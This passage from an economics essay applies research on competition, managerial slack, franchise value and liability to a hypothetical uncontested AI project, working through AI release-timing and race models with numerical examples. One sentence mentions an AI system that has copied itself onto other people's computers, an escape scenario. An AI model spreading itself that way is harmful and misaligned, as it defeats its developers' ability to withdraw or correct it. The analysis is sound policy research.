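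Raith (2003), in *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives*, reached a clearer answer by allowing firms to enter and leave the industry. When customers can switch between products more easily, prices fall and some firms leave. The remaining firms are larger, so each gains more from lower costs, and their owners offer managers stronger incentives. If five of the ten small firms in the earlier example left and the others took over their sales, a saving of 1 per unit would be worth 8 to each remaining firm instead of 4.

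This result depends on free entry and exit. If the number of firms couldn't change, tougher competition would still reduce margins, but no firms would leave and free up sales for the others. The result also depends on why competition increases. If new firms split the market into smaller pieces, each firm would have less to gain from cutting its costs.

Raith's model doesn't apply directly to a secure monopoly, because it assumes that anyone can enter the market. But its reasoning about size also suggests that a monopolist's owners have good reason to pay for better management, if they can tell when they are getting it.

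## What happened when managers were shielded from pressure or exposed to it

Theory does not settle whether managers slacken when nothing threatens them, so economists have studied sudden changes in the pressure on managers. Most often they have studied the American laws of the 1980s that protected companies from hostile takeovers, in which an outsider buys a company against its board's wishes and usually replaces the managers. Managers who let costs rise needlessly make a takeover more likely, because a buyer can profit by cutting those costs.

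Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed business combination laws. Under these laws, a buyer who acquires more than a certain share of a company without the board's prior consent cannot merge with it or sell its assets for three to five years. Corporate raiders often borrowed the purchase price and repaid it by selling some of the company's assets, so the laws made many takeovers hard to finance.

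### Higher wages and fewer hard decisions

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they feel safe. Each law covers companies registered in the state, wherever their factories are. Delaware's 1988 law protected the managers of a Delaware company with a factory in New York, but not those of a Californian company with a factory next door. Both factories faced the same local economy, so any difference that appeared between them after 1988 probably came from the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan made such comparisons for the plants of about 1,000 manufacturing companies between 1976 and 1995.

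| Outcome | Change after a law | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | Up 1.3 percent | $7.61 |
| Wages in head offices and similar sites | Up about 4 percent | Not given |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a plant in a year | Down 2.5 percentage points | 9 percent |
| Chance that a plant is newly built or bought in a year | Down 1.9 percentage points | 6 percent |
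| Plant's productivity ranking in its industry | Down 1.3 percentiles | Not applicable |
| Return on capital | Down 0.8 percentage points | 21 percent |

With their new safety, these managers built and bought fewer plants and their companies stayed about the same size, which suggests they weren't trying to run bigger companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers Hicks's quiet life. Closing a plant means laying people off and facing their union, while opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting other managers. Paying higher wages may also reduce conflict with workers. The only sign of empire building was that head office staff grew by roughly 10 percent.

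The changes in plant openings and closures are large compared with their usual rates, but the loss of efficiency is modest. In an industry with 100 plants, a plant in the middle of the productivity ranking would drop by about one place. The drop was about two places from the second year after a law, so it wasn't just temporary disruption. The fall in return on capital is less certain, because it almost disappears when the comparison allows large and small plants to follow different trends. Companies also opened unusually many plants in the year before they gained protection, which suggests that they already differed from the comparison group.

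### The same laws in competitive industries

Giroud and Mueller (2007), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether competition could keep managers working when takeovers no longer threatened them. They followed nearly 11,000 listed American companies over the same 20 years and measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10,000. On average, the laws reduced a company's yearly operating profit by 0.6 percent of its assets, but the effect varied greatly with concentration:

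change in return on assets, in percentage points = 0.1 − 3.3 × index

The predicted drop is 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth of industries, where the average index is 0.067, and 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth, where the average is 0.479. Spending on materials, wages and overheads rose only in the less competitive industries, and investment did not change in either group. This again suggests that managers avoided haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments. Investors seem to have expected the difference between industries. When newspapers first reported the laws, share prices fell by 0.54 percent in the more concentrated half of industries and hardly moved in the other half.

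For a monopolist, with an index of 1, the equation predicts a drop of 3.2 points. That figure is unreliable, because Giroud and Mueller left out the most concentrated 2.5 percent of their observations, where many of the apparent monopolies came from industry definitions that were too narrow. The effect also seems to level off. When they divided industries into three groups, the drop was close to zero in the most competitive group, 0.8 points in the middle one and 1.2 in the least competitive. Their index also counts only listed American companies, so an industry could look concentrated and still contain strong foreign or private rivals.

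The results nevertheless suggest that slack is worst when managers face neither strong rivals nor the threat of a takeover. A government AI project without rivals would face neither, so limiting slack would depend on whatever supervision the government provided.

### Did the laws really make managers safer?

Both studies assume that business combination laws gave managers much more protection than they had before. Karpoff and Wittry (2013), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, showed that this is often wrong. Thirty-eight states had very strict older takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in June 1982. A bidder typically had to warn its target 10 to 30 days in advance and then wait through state reviews that could last months. Some states threatened bidders who broke the rules with prison. About 90 percent of the companies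 protected by business combination laws had previously been protected by one of the older laws. A study that starts in 1976 therefore treats six years of strong protection as years of weak protection.

States also passed at least 153 newer takeover laws, and many companies had defences of their own. The best known is the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the raider buy new shares at a discount if the raider acquires too much of the company. In *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, Catan and Kahan (2014) criticised finance researchers for overlooking poison pills and thought they should stop using the laws as natural experiments.

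Another problem is that some companies helped to write the laws that protected them. Arizona's law was nicknamed the Greyhound Bill because executives of the bus company all but drafted it. Bertrand and Mullainathan found this reassuring because, if one threatened company was behind a law, the law was an outside event for every other company in the state. But that company is usually in the sample too, and it may have been changing for other reasons.

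Karpoff and Wittry repeated earlier tests of seven outcomes, including return on assets, cash holdings and overhead costs, while accounting for all these complications. Business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the outcomes. For five of the seven, most of the effect came from companies that had lobbied for the laws. Companies with their own defences showed no significant effect on any outcome. Karpoff and Wittry still thought researchers could learn from takeover laws if they used the full legal history.

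Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings about plants hold up against part of this criticism. Plant openings and closures were not among the seven outcomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also run their tests on 1987 to 1995 alone, well after the older laws had gone, and closures still fell by 1.7 percentage points, openings by 1.4 points and productivity by 1.3 percentiles. But these checks do not account for poison pills or the other new laws.

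Some of the findings could also be due to chance, because researchers have used the same laws to test so many outcomes. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, counted 114, of which 73 were statistically significant in the original papers. Only 28 remained significant after they raised the threshold to account for the number of tests. Wages, plant openings and plant closures were among those 28, but no measure of takeover activity or takeover prices was significant, even by the usual standard for a single test. It is strange that anti-takeover laws seem to have had a clearer effect on factories than on takeovers. Managers may have relaxed because they felt safer, whether or not they were, but none of these studies measured how safe managers felt.

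Gao and Xiao's *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) gives a broader reason for caution. AI agents reanalysed 324 papers that reuse natural experiments, including 31 on business combination laws. They reproduced 42 percent of the main results that claimed an effect in a particular direction. When the agents tried other reasonable ways of doing each analysis, on average only a quarter of the results kept both the published direction and statistical significance. However, the agents rarely had the original data, and few papers in the sample used restricted data like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The figures are therefore better evidence about the literature as a whole than about Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings on plants.

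### Lazy managers and frightened managers

A manager who opens fewer plants may want less work, or he may be afraid of losing his job if something fails. The reason matters because giving him a large stake in the company makes him work harder if he is lazy, but gives him more to lose if he is afraid.

*Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2014) found that protected managers took fewer risks. After a business combination law passed, a company's share price became about 5 percent less volatile and its cash holdings rose by 13 percent. A lazy manager might produce both results by leaving money in the bank, so Gormley and Matsa also looked at acquisitions, which take work. Protected companies made 27 percent more acquisitions than similar unprotected companies. Two thirds of the extra deals took companies into new industries, which spreads risk. Investors thought the deals were bad value, and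 the buyers' share prices fell by an average of 1.2 percent.

These managers don't seem to have been building empires either. The extra deals came from companies with high debts and weak cash flow, which had the most reason to fear bankruptcy, whereas empire builders buy most when they have plenty of spare cash. The extra deals also came from companies whose managers owned large stakes, and were most common among chief executives under 55, who had more of their careers left to protect. Caution seems to have benefited the managers personally, since those who bought more companies were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

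Gormley and Matsa also found some support for the quiet life. In companies that had little debt or whose managers owned few shares, returns tended to fall after the laws, as they would if managers had become lazier. Protection apparently made managers lazier in some companies and more cautious in others.

Gormley and Matsa's results are hard to reconcile with those of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that protected companies bought fewer plants. Gormley and Matsa blame earlier researchers' methods, especially controlling for the average behaviour of other firms. Bertrand and Mullainathan did use such an average, because their computers could not handle the full set of controls, but their estimates for plants were the same without it. They counted only manufacturing plants, which may explain part of the difference. However, Gormley and Matsa's results held when they excluded companies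 that had lobbied and when they controlled for other takeover laws and court rulings, so they answer more of Karpoff and Wittry's objections.

In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2013), Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales applied the distinction to research. They studied about 800 American companies in the 1990s and found that companies produced more patents, weighted by later citations, when pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions owned more of their shares. Institutions might increase patenting by making lazy managers work, or by protecting good managers whose projects fail, since an owner who follows the company closely can recognise bad luck.

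A small example shows how the second explanation works. Suppose a research project has an even chance of success. The manager gets a bonus of 5 if it succeeds and loses his job, which is worth 20 to him, if it fails. He would lose 7.5 on average by starting the project, so he doesn't start it, however profitable it might be for the shareholders. If the owners understood the project and would dismiss him after only one failure in five, he would gain 0.5 on average and would go ahead.

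The laziness explanation implies that institutional owners should matter less where competition is strong, because competition already makes managers work. The fear explanation implies the opposite, because competition makes failure more likely and the owners' protection more important. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales found that institutional ownership was more strongly associated with innovation in competitive industries. They also found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company. Institutions may choose companies that are about to innovate, but the association between ownership and innovation held when the researchers used additions to the S&P 500 share index, which lead many funds to buy a company's shares whatever its research prospects.

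### When rivals arrived

Unlike a takeover, which threatens the managers, a strong competitor can threaten the whole company. James Schmitz's *What Determines Productivity?* (2005) gives the clearest example of the effect of such a threat. For almost a century, iron ore mines in the United States and Canada had supplied the steelmakers around the Great Lakes without foreign competition. Then, in the early 1980s, world demand for steel weakened, and Brazilian mines offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price.

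The North American mines had hardly improved their labour productivity in ten years, but they doubled it in the next few. They also got over 50 percent more ore from a given quantity of materials. Schmitz attributes most of this to changes in working practices, which reduced overstaffing and kept machines running more of the time. The mines are a very good example of what Leibenstein described, because these improvements had been available all along.

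It is less clear that managers were responsible for the slack. Many of the old practices suited the workers, who probably agreed to give them up only when they thought their mines might close. Schmitz's case also shows the effect of a crisis, which may be much stronger than that of everyday competition. Several producers were already competing before the Brazilians arrived, so the mines were not a monopoly, but that competition hadn't been enough to change these practices.

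Broader studies find smaller effects. In *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996), Stephen Nickell examined about 670 British companies and found that those with more competitors or lower profits had faster productivity growth, and those with larger market shares had lower productivity. Giroud and Mueller point out that the link between competition and productivity doesn't have to involve managerial effort. A company with many competitors can also learn from their successes and mistakes, which an AI project without rivals could not do.

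Competition could also raise average productivity just by driving out the worst companies, without improving any of the others. Matthew Backus tested this in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020), a study of American plants that make ready-mixed concrete. Wet concrete soon hardens, so each plant competes only with others nearby, and researchers can compare many separate local markets. If competition worked by removing bad plants, the least productive ones should be missing from the more competitive markets, but Backus found no sign of this. Plants in competitive markets seemed to be more productive because competition had changed them. He thought they might be better managed, but they might also be more specialised.

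For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone managers at 732 manufacturing companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked how each company tracked production, set targets and dealt with poor performers, and scored the answers on 18 practices without telling the managers. Companies with higher scores were more productive and more profitable. Badly managed companies were more common where competition was weak, and among family companies that had passed control to the eldest son. Because the study compared companies at one point in time, it can't show whether competition improved management, since well-managed companies may be more likely to survive in tough markets.

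Bloom, Van Reenen, Carol Propper and Stephan Seiler got around that problem in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015), which studied public hospitals in England. Governments avoid closing hospitals in districts where they expect a close election, so those districts have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to their management. Each additional nearby rival improved a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more heart attack patients survived. These hospitals had no shareholders and did not operate for profit, so in this respect they are a better comparison for a government AI project than a steel company or a mine. But they still competed for patients and the funding that came with them, and their managers could lose their jobs for poor performance.

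### Research effort and production costs

Most of this evidence is about making existing products more cheaply. The Great Lakes mines doubled their labour productivity without inventing anything important. Bertrand and Mullainathan's efficiency measures cover factory output and would not show whether a company's laboratories had slowed down.

Julian Atanassov tried to fill this gap in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (2013). He found that companies produced fewer patents, and less frequently cited ones, after business combination laws protected them from takeovers. Karpoff and Wittry reproduced his results exactly, then added the other takeover laws and the relevant court decisions. The effect of business combination laws disappeared, except among the few companies that had lobbied for them. Patents and citations did fall after states passed laws endorsing poison pills, so Atanassov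 may still be right that protection reduces innovation. Several results about patent citations also passed the stricter test that Heath and colleagues applied, but that test corrects only for chance findings, not for attributing the effect of one law to another.

Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales seem to have found the opposite, that protection from dismissal encouraged innovation. The kind of protection may explain the difference. A takeover law protects managers whatever they do, so they have less reason to try. An attentive owner protects them only after looking into why a project failed, which leaves them freer to take risks.

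Research may also need some spare capacity. In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati asked managers in 264 departments of two multinational companies how much their output would suffer if they lost 10 percent of their staff time or budget. The smaller the expected loss, the more slack the department had, meaning spare people and money rather than withheld effort. Departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Nohria and Gulati argued that people with no spare time or money can't experiment, while people with too much of both keep bad projects going. The study relied on managers' accounts of their own departments and covered only two companies, so it doesn't establish how much slack is best.

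A company that cuts every spare hour to reduce production costs may also lose some of its research. Competition could therefore help a laboratory less than it helps a mine. Evidence that protected managers let costs rise doesn't show that they neglect research to the same degree.

Research slack is also harder to detect. A mine owner can compare the tonnes of ore produced per hour of work with last year's figure. If a research director reports no progress after three years, the problem may have been too hard, the approach may have been wrong, or nobody may have tried very hard. The managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied avoided closing old plants and opening new ones. The equivalent in a laboratory would be to keep funding established projects, including those that had failed, and start nothing unfamiliar. None of these studies tracked individual research projects, so nobody knows whether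 protected research managers behave this way. If they did, spending and staff numbers might still look normal.

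## When a monopolist pays for safety

Even a monopolist whose managers work hard may spend too little on safety. A firm can charge its customers for a cheaper or better product, but many of the people a safer product protects never buy it. A chemical plant's neighbours may gain more from a reliable valve than the plant's customers do, but they don't pay for it. A firm therefore often captures little of the value of its safety improvements, whether or not it has rivals.

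Alignment research has some benefits that an AI developer can charge for and others that it can't. Companies will pay for an AI model that follows their instructions reliably. But the research could also prevent a badly aligned system from harming millions of people, many of whom would never have paid the developer anything.

### Safety that customers want

A monopolist can provide the wrong amount of safety even for its own customers. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argues that this happens because prices don't reflect how much customers as a whole value an improvement. A monopolist that improves its product can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, who would stop buying if the price rose further. The other customers pay the same price, so the monopolist earns nothing extra if they value the improvement more.

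In the earlier market with twenty buyers, ten keen ones value the good at 100 and ten ordinary ones at 80. The monopolist makes it for 30 and charges 80. It could add a safety feature for 5 per unit, but it would have to add it to every unit or none, as when everybody uses the same AI model. The feature is worth 12 to each keen buyer and 2 to each ordinary buyer, so its total value is 140 and its total cost is 100. But the monopolist can't raise the price above 82 without losing the ordinary buyers. Its revenue would rise by 40 and its costs by 100, so it leaves the feature out.

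A monopolist can also add a feature that is worth less than it costs. If the feature is worth 1 to each keen buyer and 7 to each ordinary buyer, it is worth only 80 in total and still costs 100. But the monopolist can raise the price to 87 and bring in 140 more, so it adds the feature. A monopolist might oversupply safety for the same reason if the customers who hesitated to use its AI system were the ones most worried about accidents.

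Competition could solve the problem of the keen buyers, because one firm could sell the safer version for 35 while another sold the plain one for 30. It would do much less for outsiders, the people who never buy the good. If the feature also prevented harm to them of 10 per unit, adding it to all twenty units would be worth another 200 to society, but sellers would earn none of that unless customers cared about outsiders and would pay to protect them. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) uses Spence's approach to model a monopolist's choice of environmental quality.

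A regulator who wanted to correct the monopolist would need to know how much customers value safety on average, and couldn't learn this from the price. Spence suggests that rate-of-return regulation, which limits a firm's profit to a percentage of its capital, may have advantages. This limit gives the firm a reason to buy more equipment, some of which may improve safety.

### Profits that a disaster would destroy

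A firm may also avoid accidents to protect its franchise value, which is the future profit it would lose if it failed. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a monopolist that expects to earn 400 a year forever has a franchise value of 4,000. If a shortcut would add 100 to this year's profit but had a 5 percent chance of destroying the firm, the monopolist would lose 200 of franchise value on average, so it wouldn't take the shortcut. A firm that earned no economic profit would have no franchise value to protect and might take it.

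Michael Keeley tested this idea on American banks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). Deposit insurance lets a bank gamble with its depositors' money without paying them more for the risk. If the gamble succeeds, the owners keep the profit, and if it fails badly enough, the insurer pays most of the loss. Keeley argued that valuable franchises had discouraged banks from such gambles until growing competition reduced the franchises' value. He found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors considered them safer.

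Other economists doubt that market power makes banks safer overall. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that a bank with few competitors charges higher interest on its loans. Its borrowers may then take bigger risks to repay, which makes the bank more likely to fail.

Arrow argued that a monopolist's existing profit gives it less reason to innovate, but that profit is also franchise value it could lose, which gives it more reason to avoid a disaster. But the monopolist ignores any harm beyond its own loss. If the shortcut would add 300 to its profit, the monopolist would take it, even if there were a 5% chance that the failure would also cost other people 20,000, an average loss to them of 1,000.

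The disaster also has to put the profit at risk. A bank's customers can move to another bank, but customers of a secure monopolist may have nowhere else to go after an accident. A government might hesitate to close the only supplier of something important. A monopolist can therefore have an enormous franchise value and little fear of losing it.

### Releasing an AI system or testing it first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when a developer should release an AI system that might be dangerous. The model starts with a monopolist and two periods. If the system is safe, the monopolist earns a profit of 1 in each period the system is on sale, and consumers gain *C*. If the system is dangerous, releasing it causes a disaster that costs society *D*. The monopolist's liability, *L*, is the part of *D* that it has to pay.

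The monopolist can release the system in the first period, which shows for certain whether it is safe. If there is a disaster, the monopolist withdraws the system and no further harm occurs. Alternatively, it can test the system in the first period and release it in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. The test always passes a safe system but may also pass a dangerous one.

If the two periods matter equally, waiting costs the monopolist one period's profit when the system is safe. When the system is dangerous, waiting saves the monopolist *L*, provided that the test catches the danger. As long as the test catches more than half of dangerous systems, the monopolist will release immediately if:

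chance that it is safe > chance that it is dangerous × share of dangerous systems caught × *L*

A planner who cared about everyone would also count the consumers' gain and the whole of the harm, and would release immediately if:

chance that it is safe × (1 + *C*) > chance that it is dangerous × share of dangerous systems caught × *D*

Suppose that *C* is 1, *D* is 10, *L* is 2, and the test catches 80 percent of dangerous systems. If the system has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, waiting costs the monopolist 0.7 on average and saves it only 0.48, so it releases the system immediately. Waiting costs society 1.4 on average and saves it 2.4, so the planner would test first. The table shows what each would do at other levels of risk.

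| Chance that the system is dangerous | Monopolist | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Releases immediately | Releases immediately |
| 20% to 38% | Releases immediately | Tests first |
| 38% to 50% | Tests first | Tests first |
| 50% to 71% | Tests first | Never releases |
| Above 71% | Never releases | Never releases |

The monopolist takes too much risk in the second and fourth rows. Choi and colleagues show that it would always make the planner's choice if:

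*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

In this example, the right liability is 5, half of the harm, because the monopolist also gets half of the benefit from a safe system. A monopolist liable for all of the harm would be too cautious. It would release a system immediately only if the chance of danger was below 11 percent, and would abandon any system with a chance above 33 percent, although the planner would test systems with a chance of up to 50 percent.

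Better tests also make the monopolist more willing to delay release. If the test caught only 40 percent of dangerous systems, the monopolist would never use it, because such a weak test wouldn't justify giving up a period's profit. It would release the system immediately if the chance of danger was below 50 percent and abandon it otherwise. The planner wouldn't use the test either, but would release the system only if the chance of danger was below about 29 percent.

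The formula is harder to apply to a catastrophe. If *D* were 10,000, the right liability would be 5,000 times the monopolist's profit in one period, and few firms could pay that. Franchise value can make up part of the difference. In the original example, suppose an accident also cost the monopolist 3 in future profit from its other products. Its total loss would rise from 2 to 5, and its choices would match the planner's.

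The gap between a firm's loss and everybody else's varies widely among nuclear accidents. As Dubin and Rothwell note in *Preparing for the Improbable*, the public lost less from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 than the utility that owned the reactor. At Chernobyl, the damage outside the plant was enormous. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act combines private insurance with a scheme in which reactor owners insure one another. Dubin and Rothwell find that owners would run their reactors more safely if those with riskier reactors paid higher premiums, instead of every owner paying the same.

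Regulators may also know less than the developer about how dangerous a system is. Choi and colleagues cite work by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, who find that an ordinary tax on expected harm can't produce the best result if regulators don't know what the developer believes. They propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

The assumption that withdrawing the system stops the harm also matters. It is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has copied itself onto other people's computers. Releasing a system to find out whether it is safe is much less attractive if the developer can't undo the release.

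### How a rival changes the timing

Choi and colleagues then add a second developer. If both release in the same period, they share the market equally. If one releases earlier and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other arrives. The two systems may also share flaws, as AI systems built with similar methods often do.

The table below shows one developer's average profit over both periods, calculated with their equations. The calculation uses a liability of 2 and a 40 percent chance that both systems are dangerous. Otherwise, both are safe.

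| | Both wait | It releases and the rival waits | It waits and the rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, early developer keeps 75% of the market | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Perfect test, early developer keeps 90% of the market | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Test catches 80% of dangerous systems, early developer keeps 55% of the market | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

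When the early developer keeps 75 percent of the market, each developer will wait if it expects the other to wait. But if it expects the other to release, it earns 0.20 by releasing and only 0.15 by waiting. Both may release out of fear of missing out, even though both would earn more by waiting. When the early developer keeps 90 percent, each developer earns more by releasing whatever the other does, so both release in a race to the bottom. With *C* at 1 and *D* at 10, society loses 1.6 on average if both release immediately and gains 1.2 if both wait.

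The third row shows the opposite problem. Each developer would like the other to release first, because that would show whether both systems were safe. Both therefore wait, although they would earn more if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but more entry wouldn't necessarily benefit society. Society also loses from the delay if *D* is 4, so that a liability of 2 is correct, but it benefits from the delay if *D* is 10.

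A second developer can increase the danger even when both wait to test their systems. Suppose each developer's test catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and misses 20 percent. If two developers' systems share a flaw and they test separately without sharing results, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one misses it. With *D* at 10 and a 40 percent chance of danger, society gains 0.4 on average from one developer that tests first and loses 0.24 if there are two. This comparison omits the benefit of lower prices from competition, which the basic model leaves out. It also omits the benefit of developing different kinds of systems, which would be less likely to share a flaw.

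Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom is more likely when releasing early brings a larger advantage and when the systems are more similar. They suggest supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and giving academic researchers more computing power. If these measures aren't enough, they think regulators may need to prevent early releases directly.

A project without rivals could still release a system that the planner would test first, because racing a rival is only one reason to release early.

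The model also takes the chance of danger as given. A developer can wait for better information but can't spend money to make its system safer. Contest models of AI development include the choice to spend on safety, as does a recent model of companies that buy access to AI.

### One model provider and its competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market where one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays the fine or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's data helps every agency, while each agency's own data helps only itself. A similar market would arise if a single Western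 project let many companies adapt its models, as Forethought suggests it could.

The provider in this model suffers no direct loss from accidents. It invests in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer AI model, but it may invest too little because it gets only part of what they gain. Suppose that extra safety training would cost the provider 2 and save each of five agencies 1. If the provider can collect 30 percent of the savings through its fees, the training would earn it only 1.5, so it doesn't do it. The agencies would be willing to pay the full cost together, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has decided how much to invest.

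The agencies, by contrast, invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Tsoy's equations imply that when five agencies sell fairly similar services, about three quarters of what one agency gains by cutting its costs comes at the expense of the other four. If doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, the agencies aim for almost twice as much data as would maximise the industry's profit.

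This doesn't mean they make their models too safe for everyone else. When Tsoy also counts what customers gain from lower prices and larger sales, the agencies' target in this example is only about 9 percent too high. That figure leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents, and counting it could show that the target is too low.

The provider's underinvestment doesn't always make the models less safe. Each agency adds its own data until it reaches its target. If the provider collects less, the agencies make up the difference, as long as they are still collecting data themselves. But five agencies then pay separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

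Tsoy's result can also hold without a monopoly. In an extension with several providers, where agencies find it hard to switch, competition lowers the providers' fees but doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't change investment either, because the provider charges more. Minimum safety standards can raise investment, but overly strict ones may make the model unprofitable to supply.

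Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more safety data. Both restrictions limit how far the model applies to alignment. An agency will pay to prevent an embarrassing answer because it suffers much of the harm itself, but it has far less reason to pay to prevent a disaster that mostly harms outsiders. Nobody knows whether more data would make such disasters steadily less likely.

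### Nuclear plants and vehicle emissions tests

Evidence from other industries suggests that competition can improve or weaken safety. For decades, regulated utilities owned all of America's commercial nuclear reactors, and their return on investment depended little on how well they ran the reactors. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

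Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with those at other reactors over the same period. She found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation, and that the sold reactors also generated more electricity. In *Despite previous worries*, a summary of the research from the same year, she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

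Her explanation is that managers in a competitive electricity market benefit from avoiding safety incidents. When a reactor has to shut down, its owner can't sell electricity from it and loses money immediately. A utility with a nearly guaranteed return has less to lose. This resembles managerial slack, since managers who face little financial pressure may neglect maintenance as well as cost control.

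The sales changed ownership as well as competition, however, and some of the new owners ran several plants and could learn from each. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later did a replication study and raised several problems with the analysis, and Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Even a reliable improvement in everyday safety wouldn't show that a major accident had become less likely, because such accidents are too rare to compare between two groups of reactors. Owners may also become less careful when they have less future profit to protect, and Hausman noted in 2014 that some ageing plants might have trouble staying profitable.

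Vehicle emissions testing shows how competition can weaken safety. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The researchers concluded that competition pushed stations to be illegally lenient, especially because the rules limited price competition.

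Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, but other people breathe most of the pollution. A station that fails a dirty car protects those people but may lose the driver to another station. A nuclear plant's customers gain nothing from a safety incident, and the owner loses sales if the incident shuts the plant down. So competition seems more likely to improve safety when an accident costs the seller money, and to weaken it when customers want something that harms others.

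A testing station without competitors could fail dirty cars without losing their owners' business. That would remove its reason to be lenient but wouldn't give it a reason to test carefully. Its managers might pass a dirty car because they hadn't bothered to maintain the equipment, and the driver would have no reason to complain.

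## How AI race models change when the rivals are removed

Choi and colleagues started with one developer and then added a rival. Most other models of AI development start with several developers racing to be first, and are meant to explain why they take so many risks. With the rivals removed, these models nearly always predict that an uncontested project would be much safer. That prediction deserves less trust when rivals are the only thing in the model that could make a developer take risks, as is the case in some of these models.

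### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the trade-off, which later authors have built on. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

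A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so cutting corners costs it less. If nobody knows anybody's ability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses:

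precautions = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The table gives the chance of a disaster when enmity is 1, calculated with their formulas. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, while ability can add as much as 10 when *µ* is 10.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *µ* = 10 | Five teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
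| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A disaster tends to be more likely when the teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. When they know everybody's ability, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 takes precautions of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution, just as it would if it had no rivals.

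More teams usually increase the danger too, except when *µ* is large and teams know only their own ability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

In this model, a lone team would always win, so it would take every precaution and never cause a disaster. I don't think we can infer much about a real project from this, because the model assumes that the only drawback of precautions is a lower chance of winning, and that a team that takes them all is certain to succeed. Real developers have no complete list of precautions, and alignment research is partly an attempt to find out what belongs on it.

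### Two rivals may be worse than four

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. He assumes that every developer ends up with a product, and that the most reckless one determines the chance of a catastrophe that hits them all. A developer that is more careful than the others therefore protects nobody and has a weaker product. In equilibrium all developers are equally reckless, and their level of recklessness depends on the developer that most wants to win.

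A developer's benefit from making its product slightly more powerful is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. If the developers care more about avoiding the catastrophe than about winning, two is the most dangerous number. With one developer the expression is zero, and Polborn expects a single developer to be safer.

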